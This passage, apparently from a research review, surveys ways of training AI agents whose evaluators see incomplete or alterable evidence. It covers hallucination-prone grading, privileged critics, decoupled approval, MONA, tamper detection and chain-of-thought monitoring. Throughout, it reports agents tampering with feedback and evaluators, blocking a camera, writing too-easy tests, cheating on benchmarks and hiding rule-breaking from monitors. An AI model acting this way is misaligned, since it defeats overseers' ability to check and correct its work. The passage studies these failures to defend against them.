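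Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation don't necessarily encourage deception. If the simulator never sees the conversation, nothing the chatbot writes can improve the simulated product. That removes one incentive to exaggerate, but the errors still affect what the chatbot learns. For example, if the simulator usually gives products features that their descriptions omit, the chatbot would learn to recommend products with incomplete descriptions.

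### Grading that rewards guessing

An answer key also contains facts the agent may lack, and averaging can't help with those. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 attempts. If a right answer earns 1 and either a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, guessing earns about 1/365 on average, while abstaining earns nothing. More attempts make this advantage clearer. Any answer with some chance of being right also earns more on average than abstaining, so abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading.

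A penalty changes this. Let p be the agent's probability of being right, and let a wrong answer cost t.

1. Answering earns p × 1 − (1 − p) × t on average, which equals p(1 + t) − t.
2. Abstaining earns 0.
3. Answering therefore pays when p(1 + t) > t, or p > t / (1 + t).

With no penalty, any chance of being right is enough. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. Kalai and colleagues work in the other direction, starting from a desired threshold and calculating the penalty. (They print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

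If a right answer earns r, a wrong one loses w and abstaining earns a, the confidence threshold for answering becomes (a + w) / (r + w). The trained Judge in the previous section was penalized more for an unresolved verdict than for a wrong one, so its threshold was negative and answering always had a higher expected reward than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading. The exception was WildBench, whose scale could still rate an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details. They propose stating the confidence threshold for answering in each task's instructions. An agent that knows its own confidence can then do well at every threshold. If the penalty for wrong answers is unstated, no single level of caution suits all graders.

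Their evidence is a proof and a survey, and they report no experiment in which changing the grades changed a model's behaviour. The claim that benchmarks cause models to keep guessing also assumes that developers tune models to score well on them. The argument applies more directly to a reinforcement learning reward, because training maximises the grade itself.

A penalty for false claims can also make an agent check its work. Suppose an agent is 60% sure that it saved a file. The evaluator gives a reward of 1 for a correct report of success and 0 for a report that the agent couldn't confirm the save. Looking at the disk reduces the reward by 0.05. Without a penalty, claiming success without looking has an expected reward of 0.60, while looking first and claiming success only if the file is there has an expected reward of 0.55, so the agent does better by not checking. With a penalty of 3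 for a false claim, the expected reward for claiming success without looking falls to 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.60. The expected reward for checking is still 0.55, so checking is now the best choice.

Large penalties for wrong answers can stop an agent from learning early in training, when it is usually wrong. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 1, and the agent is right 10% of the time, answering earns −0.8 on average. The agent may learn to abstain on everything. Every attempt then earns 0, so there is nothing to reinforce. Developers could start with a small penalty and raise it as the agent improves.

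### A critic that sees more than the agent

Hidden facts can also help training through the critic, which predicts the reward, without entering the reward itself. The algorithm subtracts the critic's prediction from the actual reward to get the advantage, and training strengthens actions with a positive advantage. The finished agent doesn't need the critic, so the critic can use facts hidden from the agent.

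In the spare-part example, suppose the agent currently orders from the well-stocked supplier half the time and uses the shop half the time. An ordinary critic predicts 0.3, the average of 0.4 and 0.2. A critic given the stock data predicts 0.6 when the part is in stock and −0.4 when it isn't.

| | Order, in stock | Order, not in stock | Shop, in stock | Shop, not in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
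| Advantage with the ordinary critic | 0.7 | −1.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Advantage with the critic that sees the stock | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

With either critic, the average advantage, weighted by the chance of each case, is 0.1 for ordering and −0.1 for the shop, so both critics push the policy in the same direction. But the variance of the training signal is 0.42 with the ordinary critic and 0.21 with the privileged critic, so training with the privileged critic needs about half as many attempts. The privileged critic removes some of the luck that a pure outcome reward would pass on to the agent.

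The subtraction is safe because the prediction doesn't depend on which action the agent took. Venkatraman and colleagues require the extra information to be independent of the action being scored, given the history. The stock level meets this condition because it was fixed before the agent chose, but an email announcing a delayed delivery doesn't, because it exists only if the agent ordered. For the same reason, the critic may take a fixed answer key as input, but not a verifier's comments on the response it is helping to score.

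Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, show that the critic needn't see the whole state. If it receives the history together with any signal that depends on the state, the average policy update is unchanged. The law of total variance explains why the signal i can help with predicting the return G:

average of Var(G | h, i) ≤ Var(G | h)

This describes an ideal predictor, but a real network may fail to use the signal. Ebi and colleagues therefore propose two tests. Developers can run the first before training to check for statistical dependence, and the second after training to measure how much the signal improved the critic's predictions. In their experiments, well-chosen partial signals matched or beat access to the full state. A good observation for a critic only has to make returns easier to predict, which is a much weaker requirement than being safe to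 base reward on.

Venkatraman and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with 4 billion parameters. In one task, the model filled in a Sudoku one cell at a time while the critic saw the solved grid. In another, the model predicted the inputs and outputs of programs while the critic saw three other attempts at the same problem and their rewards. The model reached the highest training reward with the privileged critic in all four comparisons. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where an ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to judge a single move. Each comparison had only two or three runs per method.

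Higher training reward doesn't guarantee a better agent. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports that showing a critic the reference answers to mathematics problems sped up training, but performance on a separate competition test peaked earlier and then fell. The model may have overfitted sooner because it learned faster from a small training set.

### Why the state alone is not enough

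A critic given the state but not the agent's history can mislead training. Suppose the agent can open the supplier's stock page before choosing. It would then order when the part is in stock and use the shop otherwise, for an expected reward of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, compared with 0.4 for ordering blindly. But because opening the page doesn't change the stock, a critic given only the stock makes the same prediction before and after the agent looks, so looking appears worthless.

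Baisero and Amato prove the general point. Two histories can lead to the same belief about the state but to different actions, and so have different values, while a prediction based only on the state must have the same average for both. They add that for an agent with memory, a state-only value is generally not even well defined, because it would require averaging over histories of every possible length. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that, as a practical consequence, a state-only critic can't encourage information gathering.

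Baisero and Amato compared three critics, which saw the history, the state, or both, on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs for each setting. In the two "Heaven-Hell" tasks, the agent must visit a priest to learn which of two exits is good. Only the critic that saw both history and state led to a solution. The state-only critic also failed on two other tasks that required memory, settled on inferior behaviour in two more, and was unstable in another. It did well on the remaining task, where the history-only critic failed.

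This result is consistent with the rule that subtracting a prediction is safe, because the two concern different uses of the critic. Baisero and Amato's algorithm also uses the critic's next prediction in place of future rewards (bootstrapping), so errors in that prediction become part of the reward signal. Venkatraman and colleagues use the actual final reward and only subtract the prediction, so even a state-only critic leaves the average update correct, though it may reduce the noise less.

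When training bootstraps, the critic needs the history or something equivalent. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) shows that the state plus the policy's memory is enough, so the critic doesn't need a second network to process the history.

Researchers disagree about why the state helps. Baisero and Amato doubt that its extra information matters, and conjecture that any state drawn at random from the correct belief would work just as well. This conjecture can't hold when training subtracts the critic's prediction from the actual reward. In the spare-part example, giving the critic a randomly drawn stock level instead of the real one would raise the variance from 0.42 to 0.63, because the prediction would no longer reflect the stock level the agent actually faced.

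### Copying an expert that sees the state

Developers can also use privileged information to train an expert that sees everything, then train the agent to copy it. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, prove that the copy can remain worse than the best available policy even with unlimited data. Their counterexample has only one step, two states, two observations and two actions.

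The spare part example shows why. The expert can see the stock, so it orders when the part is there and uses the shop otherwise. An agent that can't see the stock but matches the expert's frequencies orders 70% of the time and earns 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.34, less than the 0.4 it would get by always ordering. It also never learns to open the stock page, because the expert never needs to. Venkatraman and colleagues raise a similar concern about self-distillation, in which a language model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has seen the answer or later feedback. The copy may reason in ways the model can't reproduce from its own observations.

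Copying works when the agent can always determine the state. Cai and colleagues require that the first observation reveals the first state, and that the previous state, the last action and the new observation together reveal each later state. Under this condition, the data and computation needed grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

They also study environments where the state may remain uncertain but different beliefs about it lead to measurably different observations. In these environments, the standard method with a privileged critic can need more than a polynomial number of attempts, under common assumptions about which problems are hard to compute. Their version first learns a belief about the state and then averages the critic's values over it. It needs only polynomially many attempts, though the computation grows somewhat faster than polynomially.

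Seeing the state only at the end of each attempt, as an inspecting verifier does, also provably helps. Cai and colleagues cite results showing that learning then needs only a polynomial number of attempts, without special assumptions about the environment, although computing the best policy can remain intractable. All these guarantees are for idealised problems, and none covers a large language model operating a computer. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) describes the theory of privileged critics as still largely unexplored.

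### Rewards missing after deployment

A trained agent with a fixed policy usually has no further use for rewards. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, a 2026 research note by Peter Vamplew and Cameron Foale, identifies an exception. Some agents pursue several objectives and combine them in a non-linear way, for example by considering only the objective with the lowest total reward. Their best action can depend on the rewards they have already received, so they need to know those rewards even after training.

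In a version of the note's example, an agent serves two clients, and its utility is the smaller of their two totals. Its first action gives 4 points to one client at random, and its second gives 4 points to a client of its choice. If the agent can see who received the first 4 points, it gives the next 4 to the other client and always gets a utility of 4. If it can't, it chooses the wrong client half the time and averages 2.

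A learned reward model doesn't solve this by itself. It would predict the average reward for the first step, 2 points for each client, so the agent still couldn't tell who was left out. It can still help if the agent also has a safe option that gives each client 3. An agent trained with visible rewards would ignore that option, then average 2 once deployed without visible rewards. An agent trained from the start on the reward model's predictions would take the safe option and get 3. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training on predicted rewards whenever the real ones will be missing later.

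The problem doesn't arise if the environment is fully deterministic, or if all reward comes at the end of the task. Most of the computer-using agents discussed so far avoid it because they are rewarded only once, after they stop. The problem could affect an agent that has to balance several people's interests over a long task, if only the training environment measures how well each person is served.

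## What if the agent can change what the evaluator sees?

Most of the methods discussed so far treat the evaluator's view as fixed. A screenshot may leave out what is on the disk, but the agent can't control what the screenshot records. Many agents can, however, control some of the evidence. For example, an agent that can write to the log the evaluator reads, or to the folder that holds the tests, can change the evidence without changing its work.

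### Incomplete signals and altered ones

If a signal is merely incomplete, the probability of an observation o depends only on the state s, written P(o | s). A developer can estimate this probability from past runs, and the estimate holds for new runs that end in the same states. If the agent can influence the signal, the probability also depends on the agent's action a, written P(o | s, a). Past runs then give only an average over the actions that earlier agents took. If none of those agents altered the record, the average doesn't show what the evaluator would see after an alteration.

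Suppose three checks each wrongly pass 10% of failed attempts, and their errors are independent. An evaluator that requires all three to pass would then accept only 0.1% of failed attempts. But if a single action can make all three checks pass, the evaluator accepts every failed attempt that includes that action, and the second and third checks add nothing. One check that the agent can't alter would still reject 90% of ordinary failures.

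*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) measured the effect of such a change. An automated search had found a bonus reward that helped agents learn a simulated navigation task, and all 20 training runs that used it solved the task. When the agents also had a free reset action, only 4 of 20 runs solved it, and the average learning score fell from 0.829 to 0.136. Agents trained on the task reward alone averaged 0.286 in a separate set of runs, so the bonus had probably become worse than no bonus. Late in training, the agents used the reset on 7.9% of steps, below the 14.3% expected from random choice, so counting resets would not have revealed the problem.

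*CheatBench* (2026), which tests whether agents work honestly in ten categories of task, reports that current agents often cheat. The measured rate varies with the agent's tool permissions, the grader's behaviour and the software that runs the agent. A rate from one set-up may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same agent.

### When a helpful agent would withhold information

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) show in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that even a well-behaved agent may sometimes reduce what a person can see. In their model, a human and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. Each sees part of the state, and each one's actions can affect what both observe.

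An action interferes with observations if another available action would have the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but give the human a strictly more informative view, in Blackwell's sense.

In one example, the assistant installs CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so the human does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, the human runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its errors, whereas RLHF could train an agent to hide them. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the human sees everything the assistant sees, the pair can always do as well as possible without interference.

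The result changes when the assistant knows something it can't tell the human. Suppose the human has to choose from a list of available CUDA versions. Only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the other software, and it can only hide entries. Its best policy is to hide the incompatible versions. If one of four versions is compatible, a human who picks at random succeeds 25% of the time with the full list and every time with the filtered one.

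Hiding entries counts as interference if the human knows nothing about the assistant's policy, because the filtered list then contains less information than the full one. But a human who knows the policy learns more from the filtered list, since they can tell that every remaining version is compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference, when interference is judged in light of the whole policy. If the assistant can also send messages freely, it never needs to take an interfering action. But messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them, so the researchers still expect interference to be useful in practice.

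The human's own habits can give the assistant other reasons to interfere. It might misdescribe two similar computers as different kinds in order to learn which kind the human prefers for later jobs. Letting the two communicate in both directions removes this reason. A person who makes mistakes may also choose better with less information. Suppose one of two command options is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary identifies the better option, and the full manual also gives its value. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the average results are

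- summary: 98.2% × 4 = 3.93
- manual: ½ × (73.1% × 1) + ½ × (99.9% × 7) = 3.86

The summary does slightly better because under this rule people choose less carefully when little is at stake. But the advantage depends on how reliably the person chooses. With β = 0.1, which represents a much less reliable chooser, the manual gives 2.60 and the summary gives 2.39.

A reward that penalised every loss of information would therefore discourage useful summaries and filters. But these results assume that the assistant already shares the human's goals, which developers are still trying to achieve during training. The human in the examples also uses the observations to decide what to do, not to grade the assistant. Filtering a list of software versions helps a user who has to pick one, but it could conceal a failure if an evaluator used the list to judge the agent's work.

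Developers can separate the two uses by letting the agent shorten what the user reads while giving the evaluator the full record. Emmons and colleagues similarly suggest letting users see when an assistant has withheld information and override that decision.

### Locking the evaluator

The simplest remedy is to remove the agent's access to the evidence. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) tests agents that build machine-learning models in a workspace that also contains the evaluation code. Agents often tried to tamper with the evaluator, and locking it eliminated these attempts with a limited increase in running time. The benchmark records leaks of test data separately, since an agent can obtain the answers without altering the evaluator.

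Locking the scoring code doesn't necessarily protect the files it reads. Even a direct read of stored state is unreliable if the agent can change that state without doing the task. A locked scorer can also contain a loophole. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) proposes repairing verifiers and then testing them against stronger agents not involved in the repair, which is a better test than rerunning the agent that exposed the flaw. An agent may also study a scorer it can't alter. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in an OpenAI security test seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked.

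Locking matters more when agents modify their own software. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that such agents keep their changes from one round to the next, so a change that corrupts the evaluation can affect every later round.

### Feedback on an action the agent didn't take

Access controls may not be enough when the evaluator is a person, or when the agent can reach every part of the system. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) looked for a training method that would work even if the agent could alter its feedback.

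Their method uses approval, a score for how good an action seems once the evaluator has considered its long-term effects. At each step, the algorithm does the following.

1. It draws two actions independently from the agent's policy.
2. The agent carries out one of them, a.
3. The evaluator scores the other, k, which the agent doesn't carry out.
4. Training makes k more or less likely according to the score.

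Suppose honest work deserves an approval score of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score arrives next. The agent currently chooses each half the time. In ordinary training, work scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so training favors tampering. With decoupled approval, the action the evaluator scores is chosen independently of the action the agent takes. The agent therefore tampers half the time whichever action is being scored, which adds an average of 5 to both scores. Work then averages 6 and tampering averages 5, which preserves the true difference of 1.

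The general proof is short. If δ(s, k) is the true approval and c is the corruption, the average update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) × ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) × ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k | s)]

Here ∇log π(k | s) is the direction in which training would change the policy to make k more likely. Because a and k are independent, the average of c factors out, and the remaining average is always zero. The corruption therefore adds noise but doesn't change the average update. In the example, the corruption jumps between 0 and 10 while the true difference is only 1, so the agent would need many more attempts.

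The proof requires tampering to change all scores by the same amount. If tampering added 10 only to the scores of tampering actions, those actions would average 5 and work would average 1, so the method would fail. The evaluator must also understand the task well enough to judge an action without seeing its result.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. The distance between two movable blocks stored the feedback, so the agent could change the feedback by moving the blocks.

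| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row gives a baseline for accidental disturbance, and the policy-gradient version of decoupled approval matched it. But approval alone accounts for most of the improvement. Each approval agent optimizes only the score for its current action, so it has no incentive to create later opportunities to tamper. The approval scores also came from a network trained on the true rewards, which is a much better evaluator than most developers have. Each result averages only two training runs.

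### Approval that ignores outcomes

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea that most of the benefit comes from short-sighted training. Its method rewards each step for its immediate result and for how useful the evaluator expects it to be later, but gives the step no credit for the rewards that actually follow.

One test of MONA uses a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 per box and loses 0.01 per step, so blocking the camera and pushing in a second box increases its total reward unless this takes 100 or more extra steps. Ordinary training gives the earlier step that blocked the camera credit for the second box's reward. Under MONA, that step gets credit only for its immediate reward and the evaluator's approval, and an evaluator who sees no use in blocking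 the camera won't approve of it. As expected, agents trained to look further ahead learned to block the camera, and the MONA agent didn't.

In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. Its reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. A MONA agent trained on the same rewards for each step received less reward but wrote better code.

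The protection disappeared when the approval came from outcomes. In a third task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the evaluator's forecast with the result of letting a frozen model finish the job, and the agent learned to exploit the frozen model. They therefore argue against the kind of hindsight feedback that *RLHS* uses, at least for future systems whose plans people can't follow. Outcome reward is right on average only if the agent can't influence how the evaluator measures the outcome. Whether a parcel arrived late is hard to fake, so outcome reward suits the spare-part example better than a task in which the agent writes its own tests.

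MONA doesn't prevent an agent from fooling the evaluator in a single step, and it stops the agent from learning good strategies whose value the evaluator can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues think today's systems probably don't need MONA, and they recommend improving monitoring first.

### Detecting altered measurements

Monitoring requires a way to recognise altered evidence. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides four datasets for testing ways to do this. Each example has several measurements of whether something happened. In a trusted set of examples that people understand well, the measurements always match the truth. In a larger untrusted set, some examples have all positive measurements even though the outcome didn't occur.

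A detector must distinguish these fake positives from real ones without seeing true labels from the untrusted set. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing gives 50%. In the simplest collection, short programs may remove a diamond from a vault, and three measurements test whether the diamond is still there. The training data include 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fake positives.

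Most of the detectors start with a language model trained to predict the measurements, then look for signs of tampering in its internal activity. One trains a small classifier on examples in which the measurements disagree, because a failed attempt to tamper often alters only some of them. The classifier can then look for tampering in examples where all the measurements agree.

Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault programs. On a collection of stories about an AI with a profit target, a classifier trained on the true labels was almost perfect, but no detector came close. On the most realistic collection, where the task is to tell whether a function that passes its tests is correct, no technique did much better than the baselines. Roger and colleagues wrote or generated the tampering themselves, so they didn't test whether a detector would still work after an agent had trained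 against it.

Uesato and colleagues had already tried this in their apple-collecting task. They trained a network to recognise tampering, and it detected every case by an agent that wasn't in its training data. They then used its output as a penalty in the reward and ended any episode in which it gave tampering a probability above 50%. The agent trained this way tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without triggering the detector. The same detector was more useful with an agent trained on true rewards, which had little reason to tamper. It reduced that agent's tampering from 6% to 2%.

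### Leaving observations out of the reward

Training against a detector can make it less reliable, so a developer may prefer to keep some observations for monitoring only. The main example is a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts.

There are good reasons to use the agent's reasoning in the reward. It may be the only record of why the agent did something, or the only sign that a good result came from a forbidden method. An evaluator that ignores the reasoning will reward such methods and make them more common.

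The argument against penalizing bad reasoning is that the agent may learn to hide its rule-breaking instead of stopping it. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 100 of every 1,000 attempts and its reasoning reveals 80 of them. After training with a penalty, a monitor finds only 8 per 1,000. The agent may now break the rule 10 times and still reveal 80% of the cases, or it may still break the rule 100 times and reveal only 8%. The reward would be the same in both cases, and the monitor alone couldn't distinguish them.

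A task from the MONA experiments shows how hard the evidence is to interpret. An agent rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from the rewritten text. A monitor read everything the agent wrote and penalised mentions of nationality, but decisions based on nationality were more profitable in the data. After ordinary training, the agent received almost no penalties, yet changing the nationality on an application greatly reduced its score, so the agent's decisions still depended on nationality. The penalty may not have caused this. Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and got much the same result. They think the original model was already reluctant to mention nationality.

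OpenAI's policy is to keep automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning, but it found that some graders had accidentally seen the reasoning of recent models during training. OpenAI became less worried about these incidents after investigating them, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with its analysis. OpenAI has kept the policy because it still expects that enough training with graders that see the reasoning would make that reasoning less useful to monitors. The incidents suggest that limited exposure may do little harm, but they don't establish how much would be safe.

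Observations left out of the reward can still improve training. If developers see in an agent's reasoning that it has found a loophole in a checking program, they can repair the program and train on the corrected reward. They can also use the reasoning as an independent check to estimate how many failures an evaluator accepts. This approach works less well when only the reasoning reveals the misconduct, because developers then have nothing to repair and the bad attempts continue to earn reward. Whether to include the reasoning in the reward then depends on how much harm the misconduct does now and how much developers will need the reasoning later.

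Reasoning can become less informative even when the reward ignores it, because the same model writes the reasoning and the final answer, and rewarding answers can change both. Developers who repeat training until the monitor finds nothing are also selecting for agents that the monitor misses, although choosing among ten finished models exerts much weaker selection than thousands of rewards would. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) collects training techniques that might keep reasoning readable, but notes that researchers have tested few of them and that they may make training less efficient or the model less capable.

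## Can feedback be corrected by modelling what the evaluator believes?

A developer can also change how feedback is interpreted without changing what the evaluator sees. When people praised the simulated robot hand for grasping a ball it was not touching, training treated the praise as approval of what the hand had actually done. Lang and Forré propose treating such praise as approval of what the people believed had happened. If the developer knows that an evaluator believed the hand was holding the ball, the praise is accurate information about the value of grasping, and the developer can use it to reward real grasping.

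Mistaken feedback can therefore still be useful, but the developer needs to know both what the evaluator believed and what the agent actually did, because the learned values have to apply to real events. The method suits cases where software can read a full record that people can't see or don't have time to read. The developer still needs feedback in these cases, because the record doesn't show how much people mind each event.

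### What the comparisons can determine

Lang and colleagues work out how much a developer could learn if the evaluator's beliefs were known exactly. They put the beliefs in a matrix B, with a row for each sequence of observations and a column for each trajectory. Multiplying B by the true returns G gives the returns the evaluator expects. A second matrix, Γ, converts a reward for each state into a return for each trajectory.

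Theorem 5.2 in their paper assumes that the evaluator follows the Boltzmann choice rule and supplies unlimited comparisons. A return function G̃ then fits all the evaluator's choices exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ belongs to both the kernel of B and the image of Γ. The kernel of B contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under each of the evaluator's beliefs. The image of Γ contains every return function that some assignment of rewards to states can produce. The overlap of the two is the return ambiguity. The proof is short.

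1. Under the choice rule, each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference between two expected returns.
2. Together, these differences determine B × G up to a constant.
3. Two return functions with the same B × G differ by something that B turns into zero.
4. Both functions come from rewards on states, so their difference must as well.

If the overlap contains only zero, the comparisons determine the returns up to a constant. Otherwise, the ambiguity can change which policy is best, unlike the potential-based shaping described earlier.

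Suppose two runs both end with CUDA installed and produce identical logs that report success. One run was clean and is worth 10. In the other, the agent discarded error messages that the user would have wanted to read, and the run is worth 5. The evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that such a log comes from a clean run, so the expected return is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. This average is all we can learn about the two outcomes from the feedback.

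| Value of clean success | Value of success with discarded errors | Average under the evaluator's belief | Run that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 9 | Clean |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | Neither |
| 8 | 13 | 9 | Discarded errors |

All three rows fit the feedback equally well. Standard RLHF infers the middle one, because it gives both runs the value that the log appears to have. A corrected method could select any of them, including the last, which would be worse than making no correction. Lang and colleagues also give an example where some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does.

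The restriction to the image of Γ can remove the ambiguity, because a state must have the same reward in every trajectory. Suppose some logs also contain an early warning that has no value in itself but makes the evaluator suspicious. The evaluator thinks a successful run is 80% likely to be clean without the warning and 50% likely with it. If x is the value of a clean success and y the value of a success with discarded errors, the two logs have expected returns of 0.8x + 0.2y and 0.5x + 0.5y, which differ by 0.3(x − y).

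With the true values, the difference is 1.5, and an evaluator with β = 1 prefers the log without the warning 82% of the time. A developer who knows both beliefs can work back from 82% to 1.5, divide by 0.3, and conclude that the penalty for discarding errors is 5, even though the evaluator has never seen a discarded message.

Both situations occur in the earlier installation examples. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discards errors, so the feedback is compatible with an arbitrarily high reward for succeeding while discarding errors. In the NumPy example the evaluator is also uncertain, but the requirement that returns be sums of state rewards rules out every alternative.

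### Tests with a known belief

Lang and colleagues tested the correction on these two examples, again by fitting a reward model to a synthetic evaluator's choices and computing the best policy under that model. The correction adds one step to standard RLHF. Before comparing the reward model's returns with the evaluator's choices, the program uses B to average the returns, which predicts the return the evaluator would expect after each sequence of observations.

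| Task | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief | Standard RLHF chose | Corrected RLHF chose | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | Suspicion 0.5 | Discard errors | Discard errors | Log errors |
| CUDA | 10% | Suspicion 0.9 | Log errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | Trust 0.9 | Stop | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy | 50% | Trust 0.1 | Install verbosely | Install quietly | Install quietly |

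The standard method never found the best policy. The corrected method failed only in the first row, which Lang and colleagues attribute to the remaining ambiguity. Their theory predicts ambiguity in the second row too, and they consider the success there luck. The evidence for the correction therefore comes from the two NumPy cases, the only ones where the feedback contained enough information.

The NumPy result is still striking because the correction found the quiet installation at both trust levels tested, while standard RLHF could not have found it at any level. The evaluator is no better informed and, at a trust level of 0.1, still underestimates the quiet installer's return by 2.25 on average, but this error no longer affects training.

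These were very favourable conditions. The method received the evaluator's true choice probabilities instead of a sample of choices, and the developers knew B because they had written it.

### Beliefs about features

For a real task, nobody could write B down. An agent with ten possible actions at each of 20 steps can produce up to 10²⁰ sequences of actions, and B needs a probability for every possible trajectory after every sequence of observations. Lang and Forré therefore describe trajectories by a limited set of features, such as whether a program runs or contains a security hole. In their model, the true return and the evaluator's rating are

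G(trajectory) = Σ λᵢ × Rᵢ

rating(observation) = Σ εᵢ × Rᵢ

where λᵢ is how strongly feature i is really present, εᵢ is how strongly the evaluator believes it to be present, and Rᵢ is how much they value it. The evaluator's mistakes appear only in the gap between ε and λ. For simplicity, the main theory has evaluators give numerical ratings instead of comparisons.

A belief model of this kind is complete if the ratings uniquely determine the return. This holds if the true features of every possible trajectory can be written as a weighted sum of the features that the evaluator believed were present in the rated observations, even when the evaluator is wrong about some trajectories.

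In one of the paper's examples, an evaluator reviews four programs and rates them. Four features matter: vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator misses a vulnerability in one program and doesn't think any of the others has one. Their ratings therefore contain no information about how they value vulnerabilities, and a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the feedback perfectly.

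Adding a fifth program, in which the evaluator notices a vulnerability, solves the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that the evaluator gives 3 to the program they think is merely valid and −2 to the one they think is valid but vulnerable. A vulnerability must then be worth −5. If the developer knows that the program rated 3 also had a vulnerability, they can calculate its true return as 3 − 5 = −2, even though the evaluator never found the flaw.

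This calculation works even if the fifth program contains no vulnerability, as long as the evaluator thinks it does, because a false alarm shows just as clearly how much they dislike vulnerabilities. But the evaluator has to believe, at least sometimes, that each kind of problem is present. This is a much weaker requirement than catching every problem, though it isn't met for a kind of misconduct that no evaluator has ever suspected, and training can produce new kinds.

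### Models that need not match the evaluator

The developer still has to know which features the evaluator uses and what they believe about each one. Lang and Forré relax this requirement with the idea of covering, which lets the developer's features differ from the evaluator's. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true returns and ratings that the other allows. If the developer's model is complete and covers the evaluator's real one, any feature values that reproduce the ratings also give the correct returns.

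The paper illustrates this with a simplified robot hand. The hand and a button each occupy a square of a two-by-two grid, and pressing earns a reward only when both are in the same square. The evaluator looks from below, so they see which columns the hand and button are in and whether the hand pressed, but not the rows. They don't care about orientation, so rotations and mirror images of an arrangement count as the same for them.

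The developer's model instead treats all 16 arrangements as different. It covers the evaluator's model, and it is complete if the developer also requires that only presses can earn reward and that symmetrical arrangements earn the same reward. Without the symmetry requirement, the model still covers the evaluator's but is not complete, because it allows a reward of 1 for pressing in one arrangement and −1 for pressing in its upside-down image, and these cancel in every view from below.

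The developer's model has to be general enough to include the real evaluator but restricted enough to leave no ambiguity. Making the model more general can't reduce the ambiguity. The developer also can't check directly that the model covers the real evaluator, because that would require knowing the evaluator's model, which the developer doesn't know.

Lang and Forré suggest a two-stage method in which a large pretrained model supplies the features. Researchers have found that such models often represent human concepts as directions in their internal activity, so a linear function of that activity might express whatever the evaluator cares about.

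1. The developer gives the model what the evaluator saw and fits a linear function that predicts the evaluator's ratings from its internal activity.
2. The developer then gives the model the full trajectory and uses the same function to calculate the reward.

If the evaluator's only problem is missing information, this amounts to ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model sees only the evaluator's observations, rather than the whole trajectory, while it learns from their ratings. In the file-editing example, the reward model would learn from screenshots that people like saved files, then apply this preference when it can read the disk.

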